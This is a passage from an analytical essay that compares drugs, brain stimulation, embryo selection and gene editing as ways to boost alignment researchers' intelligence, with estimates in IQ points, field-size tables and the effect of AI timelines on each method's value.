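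Picking the 500 variants with the largest estimated effects favours those whose estimates chance has exaggerated, as picking the best of eight modafinil results did. Statistical shrinkage can correct for this, but the corrected estimate depends on the assumed distribution of effects. In 2023, Denecke and Korpan thought embryo editing with the data then available could add at most around 30 points. In 2025 they estimated 50, and Denecke later said revised assumptions, including a better score and a deduction for family background, had raised the figure to about 85. These increases came from data and modelling, since nobody had tested the edits.

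As before, the projected gain shrinks to the extent that a score's accuracy comes from family background. A gain of 50 points falls to 44 if the score loses 12% of its accuracy within families, as Herasight's did in its British sample, and to 25 if it loses half, as the score in the British twins did.

Nobody has shown that they can edit hundreds of different sites in one human stem cell. Denecke and Korpan mention a student in the geneticist George Church's laboratory who made several thousand edits in one cell, but all of them targeted copies of a single gene repeated throughout the genome. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the state of the art at about ten cumulative edits, and no more than about five in an embryo edited directly, because the editing has to finish before the first cell division. *Superbabies putting the pieces together*, an outside review of these proposals, also concluded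 that editing on the required scale wasn't yet possible. At the average of 0.1 points per edit, ten edits would add 1 point. Because the most valuable edits come first, the actual gain might be 2 or 3 points, similar to the estimate for modafinil but permanent.

Errors accumulate with the number of edits. If each edit has a 0.1% chance of damaging something else, about 61% of cells are undamaged after 500 edits. If the chance is 1%, fewer than 1% are. With stem cells, a laboratory could edit in batches, sequence the DNA after each one, and continue only with undamaged cells. It can't do that with an embryo, so large-scale editing depends on solving the epigenetic problem first.

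### Editing against disease

The most prominent academic treatment of the idea is *Heritable polygenic editing*, which Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025. They calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, schizophrenia and major depression. They expect such editing to become feasible within three decades.

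Such results don't imply equally dramatic gains in IQ. Some diseases have a few variants with large effects, while nearly all known variants for intelligence have tiny ones. Disease risk also falls steeply with a modest change in the underlying tendency. If 5% of people develop a disease because their combined risk factors exceed some threshold, lowering those combined factors by 1 SD cuts the chance to about 0.4%, a twelvefold reduction, whereas raising IQ by 1 SD adds 15 points.

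Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in *Nature* that editing embryos against such diseases is unsafe and unproven. They objected that researchers often don't know which variants are causal, that a variant which protects against one disease may increase the risk of another, and that present tools can't safely make so many changes. Visscher and colleagues had already called the method speculative and discussed such conflicting effects, so the two groups disagree less about the science than about how useful the calculation is before these problems are solved. The objections are stronger for intelligence, which would need many more edits and has no single laboratory measurement, such as cholesterol, to show early on that the edits had worked.

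### Editing adult brains

Editing adults would avoid a wait of twenty years or more and could help people who already work on alignment. In 2023, Denecke and Korpan proposed putting editors inside tiny bubbles of fat, like those in some COVID-19 vaccines, and injecting them into the blood. The bubbles would have to avoid the liver, cross the blood-brain barrier, and reach a large share of the brain's about 200 billion cells. Viruses can also deliver editors, but the immune system learns to attack them, which makes repeated doses difficult.

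Their estimate starts from the gain that the same edits would produce in an embryo and applies five discounts:

- about 50% of the edits succeed in an average cell;
- a variant has about 50% of its usual effect, because some genes matter only while the brain is developing;
- editors can reach about 90% of the variants;
- 98% of the variants lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, where a mistake would be most dangerous;
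- 95% of the benefit survives unintended damage.

Together these leave

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

of the embryo gain, a reduction of 79%. The 30 points that they then expected for embryos become about 6 for adults, and the later projection of 50 would become about 10.

The second discount is the least certain, and nobody has the animal data that would settle it. Denecke and Korpan point out that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain. But they also cite DCX, a gene active in young neurons, whose activity falls about eightyfold between the second trimester of pregnancy and age 27. One commenter thought that adults might retain only 1% to 20% of a variant's effect, which would shrink the gain from 6 points to between 0.1 and 2.5.

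Denecke and Korpan also projected that a database of 3 million people and 2,500 edits could bring the adult gain above 100 points. tsvibt's ceiling is much lower, at 2 or 3 SDs (30 to 45 points), and he calls even that optimistic. Under Denecke and Korpan's discounts, an adult gain of that size would require edits that added about 145 to 215 points in an embryo. They couldn't check effects anywhere near that large, so tsvibt's ceiling isn't a forecast.

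The manager of a cell-therapy laboratory commented under *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing* that choosing and making the edits was relatively easy, but delivering editors inside a living body at scale was hard. In 2023 Denecke gave the project a 10% chance of having something ready for human tests within five years. According to the Bloomberg article, his company later switched from adults to reproductive cells.

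### Beyond the observed range

All these projections assume that genetic effects keep adding up at scores far above any in the data. In a database of 500,000 people, the highest polygenic score would be about 4.7 SDs above the mean, and only about 700 people would be above 3 SDs. With an accuracy between 0.33 and 0.448, that top score corresponds to a gain of 24 to 32 IQ points. Researchers can check whether higher scores still go with higher ability up to about 4.7 SDs, but the data become sparse well below that level. No person has ever had a genome with a score of 10 SDs, let alone 21.

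The 2023 model extrapolates linearly and predicts an IQ of about 900 for a genome with the favourable version of every known variant. Denecke and Korpan don't believe this number and expect the model to fail at some point, but they think it should hold a little beyond the present human range.

A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* described one way that adding up the effects of many edits could overstate the gain. Many variants might work by adjusting a smaller number of settings in the brain, each with a best value. If the best value of a setting is 10, an average person is at 9, and each edit adds 0.1, then the first ten edits help. After 20 edits, the setting is as far from the best value as it was at the start, and after 50 it is four times as far. A study of the existing population could miss this problem, because few people carry enough of these variants to overshoot, so the effects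 still look additive.

Height is an encouraging case because ordinary variants can evidently add up to an extreme difference. The basketball player Shawn Bradley is more than 7 SDs taller than the average man, and geneticists who studied him found an extremely high polygenic score and no sign of the hormonal disorder that causes many cases of gigantism. But the geneticists picked him because he was so tall, and one person can't show how often such a genome produces a healthy adult. A body part can also keep getting longer more easily than a brain can keep getting better.

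Side effects that are negligible after one round of selection become large after many. For example, IQ has a negative genetic correlation with conscientiousness. If the correlation is −0.25 and the two traits are equally heritable, a genetic gain of 3.3 SDs in IQ would lower conscientiousness by about 0.8 SDs, and a gain of 7 SDs would lower it by about 1.75. The larger drop would take a person of average conscientiousness to the 4th percentile, which would make it harder to work for years on one problem. With perfect knowledge of the genetics, a project could hold conscientiousness constant and lose only about 3% of the IQ gain. This would require a good polygenic score for conscientiousness, and traits that nobody has measured can't be protected in the same way.

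Denecke and Korpan reply that most genetic correlations between diseases are small and the larger ones are mostly favourable. They make an exception for immunity. A variant of the gene ERAP2 rose from 40% to 70% of the Danish population in about a century because it protected people from plague, and today it increases the risk of Crohn's disease. Data from a century without plague would not show that benefit, so a variant's value can depend on dangers that the database doesn't cover.

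### What breeding shows

Breeders have pushed traits well past their original range. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that chickens are about 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly because breeding combined existing variants in one bird, not because of new mutations. When Canadian researchers raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, the birds weighed about 0.9 kg and 4.2 kg respectively at 56 days. Plant breeders in Illinois have selected maize for oil since 1896, and one line has gone from about 5% oil to about 20%, far above any of the original plants.

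This is strong evidence that a population contains much more usable variation than any individual displays. It also counts against the idea that 50 points is impossible because no parent has all the right variants. But breeders took many generations, grew animals and plants in every one, and discarded those that failed. A laboratory that ran nine rounds in culture would skip those tests, and any mistake would be discovered only as the child grew up. Modern broilers also suffer from leg and heart problems, and *How to Make Superbabies* attributes their poor health to breeders who care about health only when it affects production. Parents would choose differently, but wanting a healthy child isn't enough to identify which combinations of variants are healthy at 10 SDs.

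In a rat experiment closer to the question of intelligence, the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding separate lines in the 1920s from the rats that made the fewest and the most errors in a maze. Within about seven generations, the lines' error counts barely overlapped. In 1949, Lloyd Searle tested their descendants on other tasks and found that the "maze-bright" rats weren't generally better learners and that the lines also differed in motivation and fearfulness. Selection had improved performance in Tryon's maze without clearly improving general ability. Herasight's analysis of eight tests suggests that human polygenic scores capture general ability better than Tryon's selection did, but only for differences between existing people.

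Evidence from living people supports a gain of at most about 25 or 30 IQ points for one child, if the missing laboratory steps work. A gain of 50 points is a reasonable projection from a model, but nobody has tested the model for gains that large. The only support for a gain of 105 points is the analogy with breeding chickens and maize.

### Laboratories, companies and the law in 2026

Laboratory work has advanced in the past year, but only on single genes. In June 2026, Dieter Egli of Columbia University and his colleagues posted a study of base editing in early human embryos. They delivered the editor as a protein, after finding that the usual messenger RNA harmed the embryos, and detected no chromosomal damage. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that they still called clinical use premature.

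A study in *Nature* edited the cholesterol gene PCSK9 in one-cell human embryos. In some embryos, every copy of the gene changed as planned and development continued for several days, according to Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu*. But the researchers also found unintended changes near the target and elsewhere, embryos whose cells were edited differently from one another, and rare chromosomal damage. If a single edit still causes these problems, making 500 in one embryo is a long way off. Amander Clark, a stem-cell biologist in Los Angeles, said in diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* that she saw no future for embryo editing six years ago, but that the new work reopens the possibility of using it as treatment.

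Bootstrap Bio, the company most interested in intelligence among those that hoped to edit embryos, stopped work in late 2025, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, according to a post by its co-founder Cathy Tie cited by Undark (2026). Tie now runs Origin Genomics in New York, which tests editors on stem cells from donated embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the company's aim as preventing inherited diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, is doing similar work. Success with these diseases would improve the tools, but correcting one harmful mutation doesn't require editing hundreds of variants or knowing how they combine.

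Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in about 70 countries, including the United States, where a clause in the yearly budget law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that no court has tested whether the agency has authority over such procedures, that more than a dozen countries have no ban, and that five others, including Italy and the United Arab Emirates, allow exceptions, mostly for health. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, went to prison for three years. Three organizations for cell and gene therapy have since called for a ten-year worldwide ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Even where heritable editing is legal, the exceptions and companies'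 plans concern disease, and a project to raise intelligence would have to win acceptance separately.

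## Comparing the gains across a whole research field

Every method now has an estimate in IQ points, so a drug that works the same day and a genetic method that nobody has tried can go in the same table. The third column shows each gain as a fraction of 105 points (7 SDs), which is how far above average tsvibt wants many people to be.

| Method | IQ points | Share of 105 points | Who could receive it | When it acts | Basis |
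|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) | 2% | adults, including today's researchers | for hours after a dose | measured on short tests |
| Methylphenidate | 3.2 (1.1 to 5.3) | 3% | adults | for hours after a dose | measured on short tests |
| Alternating current | 2.4 (0.8 to 4.0) | 2% | adults | during or soon after a session | measured on short tests |
| Direct current added to training | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.3) | 2% | adults | after weeks of training | measured on working memory |
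| Working-memory training, far transfer | about 0 | 0% | adults | no effect shown | measured |
| Catching up on sleep, reasoning | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | 1% | people short of sleep | until the next loss of sleep | measured |
| One extra year of school | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2% | teenagers | for decades | measured |
| Embryo selection, ordinary IVF cycle | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3% | children of IVF patients | 20 to 25 years later | projected |
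| Embryo selection, best of ten | about 7 (4 to 7) | 7% | children of couples with ten usable embryos | 20 to 25 years later | projected |
| Gene editing in adults | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10% | adults | unknown | projected |
| 10 SDs of selection in the laboratory | 50 (23 to 67) | 48% | children not yet conceived | perhaps 40 to 50 years from now | projected |
| 500 edits to an embryo | 50 (25 to 85) | 48% | children not yet conceived | perhaps 40 to 50 years from now | projected |

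No enhancement measured in healthy, rested adults adds more than about 5 points, even on the most generous conversion. Every larger figure comes from a calculation about genes.

The shares apply to someone who starts at 100. A researcher who starts at 145 has only 60 points left to gain, so modafinil would cover 3% of the distance and a 50-point gain would cover 83%. But that researcher can't get a 50-point gain, because the methods that might produce it work only on embryos.

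### If everyone's output adds up

The share of 105 points is the wrong measure if progress is simply the sum of what everyone in a field produces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, imagined a cheap, completely safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Hardly anyone who took it would notice. But if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 more scientists had joined:

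10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

Bostrom argued that even Einstein or Darwin at their best could not contribute as much in a year as the inventor of such a drug. A small improvement that helps every field can be worth more than a large one that helps only one.

This assumes that 1% better performance produces 1% more output, which roughly matches the earlier estimate for one IQ point. It also assumes that extra scientists are as useful as existing ones, though they often add less. About eighteen times as many people work on transistors as in 1971, yet the number of transistors on a chip has kept growing at about 35% a year. Diminishing returns reduce the value of better performance as well as of extra staff, so a 2% performance gain could still equal 2% more people even if neither produced 2% more progress.

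Alignment is a tiny field, so the same percentage gain is equivalent to adding far fewer people than in a large field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 68 active organizations that do technical AI safety work and estimates their combined staff at the equivalent of 620 full-time people. Staff numbers had been growing by about 21% a year. The author found many of the organizations with an AI search tool and estimated their size from their websites. Commenters objected that the list leaves out people who do safety research at universities and companies without calling it that.

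Counts of safety staff at the big AI companies differ a lot. The list has 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. The count comes without a definition of a safety role, so it may include people who work on policy or moderate content. Using it in place of the 85 would raise the total from 620 to about 910.

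Broader estimates are higher still. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. tsvibt's figure for AI safety was about 3,000.

At the other extreme, only about a dozen of the 620 belong to groups listed under theoretical research or agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agents are. These categories are probably the closest match to the theory-first work that advocates of the enhance-then-align strategy have in mind.

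The table converts a 2% gain in output, roughly the optimistic estimate for modafinil, into added staff. The last column assumes the drug covers 30% of everyone's working hours.

| Who counts as the field | People | Added staff from a 2% gain | If the drug covers 30% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory groups on the 2025 list | 12 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Safety staff at four AI companies (Olson) | 373 | 7 | 2 |
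| Technical safety staff (*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*) | 620 | 12 | 4 |
| The 2025 list with Olson's company figures | 910 | 18 | 5 |
| tsvibt's estimate | 3,000 | 60 | 18 |

A field of 620 people growing 21% a year adds 12 people in about five weeks. Training programmes for new safety researchers expect another 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so the field could probably match the drug's effect by hiring a few more of them.

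The comparison with new staff slightly understates the drug's value. The field most lacks experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers, and a drug could help people who already have that experience. Two per cent more work from them might be worth more than a dozen beginners. But the knapsack trial suggests that the most valuable researchers might be the ones who should avoid the drugs.

Bostrom's argument also treats all scientific progress as a benefit. A drug that helped alignment researchers would also be available to the people making AI more powerful. If all 11,000 employees of the four companies became 2% more productive, the companies would gain the equivalent of 220 workers, about 7 of them in safety and 213 elsewhere. Many of the 213 would be in sales or administration, but the ratio of safety work to other work would stay at about 1 to 28. Alignment would gain relative to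 other work only if its researchers used the treatment more than everyone else did.

### If only people above a threshold matter

If people below some level of ability never make decisive progress, what matters is how many people a treatment lifts over that threshold.

If everyone alive gained 2 IQ points, the number of people above 145 would rise by about half, from 11 million to 17 million. The expected number above 205 would rise proportionally more, from 0.01 to about 0.03, but there would still very likely be no one above that level. If the field's 3,000 researchers were a random sample of people with IQs above 130, the chance that any of them was above 205 would rise from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 2.3 million.

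The next table gives the results for a million people who start with an average IQ of 100 and an SD of 15. The second column uses the earlier estimate of 1% more output per IQ point.

| Gain per person | Extra output | Number above 145 | Expected number above 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1,350 | 0.000001 |
| 2 points | 2% | 2,070 | 0.000003 |
| 7 points | 7% | 5,600 | 0.00003 |
| 50 points | 50% | 630,000 | 120 |
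| 105 points | 105% | nearly all | 500,000 |

A 50-point IQ gain is worth 25 times as much as a 2-point gain if every point adds the same output, but tens of millions of times as much if only people with IQs above 205 contribute. The choice between these two models affects the estimate far more than any correction to the effect size of modafinil.

The truth could be somewhere between them. If each point multiplies output by 2.6%, the figure for very unequal fields, then a 2-point gain adds 5% to a person's output and a 50-point gain makes them 3.7 times as productive. The larger gain is then worth about 50 times as much as the smaller. This version has no threshold, which fits tsvibt's own view that nothing special happens at 7 SDs.

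A small gain would move more people over a lower threshold. If the threshold were 190, a 2-point gain for everyone would raise the expected number of people above it from 8 to 18. The ten additional people would have started just below the threshold, and a drug would put them above it for only a few hours at a time.

For the large genetic gains, the average IQ the children would have had without enhancement matters as much as the number of children. Millidge guesses, very roughly, that producing one enhanced child might eventually cost $100,000. At that price, a programme with a budget of $1 trillion a year, similar to spending on data centres, could produce 10 million a year. If the children would otherwise have averaged 100 and each gained 50 points, about 1,200 a year would have IQs above 205, at a cost of about $800 million for each person above that threshold. If they would otherwise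 have averaged 130, about 480,000 a year would be above it, at about $2 million each.

### Adding small gains together

Combining several small treatments would still fall far short of the 105-point target. Adding the central estimates for modafinil, methylphenidate, alternating current, and direct current with training gives 9.4 points, or 9% of the target. Adding the high estimates gives 15.6 points, or 15%. Reaching the target would take more than fifty treatments worth 2 points each, even if their effects added up perfectly.

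The effects of these treatments probably don't add up perfectly. Modafinil and methylphenidate both increase dopamine activity, so a second drug could take people past the best level and undo the benefit of the first. Two treatments can also fix the same problem. Someone who starts sleeping properly has less for modafinil to restore, so adding the gains from sleep and the drug would count part of the improvement twice.

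We have very little evidence on combinations of enhancements. In the stimulant trials with chess and the knapsack problem, participants took each drug in a separate session. Wang and colleagues' studies of direct current with training came closer to testing a combination, but no group received the current without training, so they can't show whether the two work better together than apart.

A proper test would give each person a placebo, drug A, drug B and both drugs, in varying order. Suppose each drug alone improves scores by 0.12 SDs. The test would have to distinguish a combined gain of 0.24 SDs from one of 0.12 SDs, in which the second drug adds nothing. If a person's scores in different sessions correlate at 0.7, the researchers would need about 650 people, each tested four times, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 16 times as many people as took part in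 either the chess trial or the knapsack trial.

Genetic gains are more likely to add up. Suppose an embryo is 7 points above its average sibling and a typical variant is worth 0.2 points. The embryo then has the equivalent of about 35 extra favourable variants, out of at least 10,000 that affect intelligence. Most of the useful edits would still be available, so selecting an embryo and then editing it should give nearly the sum of the two gains. This conclusion is only as reliable as the additive model of genetic effects is for large gains.

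### Waiting times and AI forecasts

A researcher can take modafinil today, whereas an embryo selected today could become a researcher in 20 to 25 years, between about 2047 and 2052. Millidge expects large-scale genetic enhancement to take much longer. He allows 15 to 30 years to develop the methods, including artificial wombs and eggs grown from stem cells, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and more years for them to solve anything. That comes to at least 40 to 50 years, or about 2065 to 2075.

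There may not be that much time before advanced AI arrives. Millidge notes that people in AI now consider a ten-year forecast, to 2035, a long one. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares mention 2028 and 2032 as possible years for the next basic breakthrough in algorithms. In slower forecasts, AI becomes able to do most expert work around the middle of the century. Even then, a child selected as an embryo this year would be about 23 and probably still a student. Large-scale enhancement would arrive in time only if AI came even later than in the slower forecasts.

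Drugs would be available early enough on any forecast, but they would achieve little. If every alignment researcher produced 1.8% more for ten years, the field would gain about nine weeks of its present output. If the drug took effect during only 30% of working hours, the field would gain less than three weeks.

tsvibt replies to the objection about time that the relevant comparison is with doing nothing. If strong enhancement is otherwise 40 to 50 years away, work that brings it forward by ten years still reduces the risk in every future where AI takes that long. This is a fair reason to fund some research, but how much it is worth depends on the probability of such a future, and someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly arrive by 2035 should give it little weight.

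Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the race by requiring AI development to stop first. They doubt that even people well beyond Einstein's level could design a safe superintelligence quickly under the pressure of an arms race, even if today's AI helped develop the medical technology and such people appeared early. They are also very uncertain that enhancement would work, and recommend it as one of several alternatives to pursue during a halt.

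The length of the halt then determines which methods are useful. If it lasted ten years, ordinary alignment research could continue with whatever small help drugs provide, but the first children selected during the halt would still be in primary school when it ended. To fit Millidge's timetable, governments would have to maintain the halt until at least the 2060s.

### What AI systems already contribute

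AI systems already do some alignment research, and on tasks with a clear score they seem to add far more than a 2% gain would. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where some of the team work. The agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For seven of these problems, the team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and a researcher $150. A 2% gain adds 48 minutes to a researcher's 40-hour week, which is worth $120 at that rate, enough to pay for 30 hours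 of an agent's time. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The experiment also covered only problems that benchmarks can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research are hard to check, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss. Yudkowsky and Soares want cleverer humans for those parts, and the experiment did not measure what AI can contribute to them.

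### What would change the ranking

To see which uncertainty matters most, we can calculate how much extra work each method would add before some deadline, and then change one input at a time. If output adds up,

extra work = IQ points × output per point × share of work covered × (deadline − waiting time)

The comparison measures gains in years of the field's present output. In the base case, the deadline is 50 years away and each additional IQ point raises output by 1%. Modafinil adds 1.8 points during 30% of working hours, starting now. Embryo selection adds 7 points after 25 years, and a stronger genetic method adds 50 points after 45 years. The comparison assumes that everyone in the field receives each method as soon as it can take effect. This assumption is extremely generous to the genetic methods, because every researcher would have to come from a treated embryo.

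| Change from the base case | Modafinil | Embryo selection | 50-point genetic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Output per point is 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Output per point is 2.6% | 0.70 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Modafinil adds 3.0 points | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Modafinil covers all working hours | 0.90 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Embryo selection adds only 1 point | 0.27 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Polygenic scores have an accuracy of 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
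| Genetic methods reach one researcher in ten | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| The 50-point method has a 10% chance of working | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Deadline in 10 years | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline in 30 years | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Deadline in 60 years | 0.32 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Output per IQ point is the most disputed number in the conversion, but it doesn't affect the ranking because it multiplies every result equally. The size of the field doesn't affect the ranking either. More precise trials of modafinil wouldn't change it, since modafinil ranks last in the base case even at its high estimate.

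The share of researchers that a genetic method reaches matters much more. If only one in ten comes from a treated embryo, all three methods add about the same amount of work, with modafinil slightly ahead. The share who come from selected embryos will probably be below one in ten in 2051 unless the practice becomes common soon.

The ranking depends most on the deadline. If the deadline is less than 25 years away, neither genetic method adds anything, however accurate the scores or effective the edits. The 50-point method still adds nothing by year 45, but it overtakes embryo selection before year 50. Moving the deadline by five years can therefore matter more than doubling the projected gain.

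With a threshold at 205, modafinil and a single round of embryo selection would add practically nothing in any row of the table. The 50-point method would add something only if the deadline were more than 45 years away. Even then, if the IQs of 3,000 treated researchers would otherwise have averaged 100, we would expect fewer than one of them to exceed the threshold. If their IQs would otherwise have averaged 130, we would expect about 140 of the researchers to exceed it.
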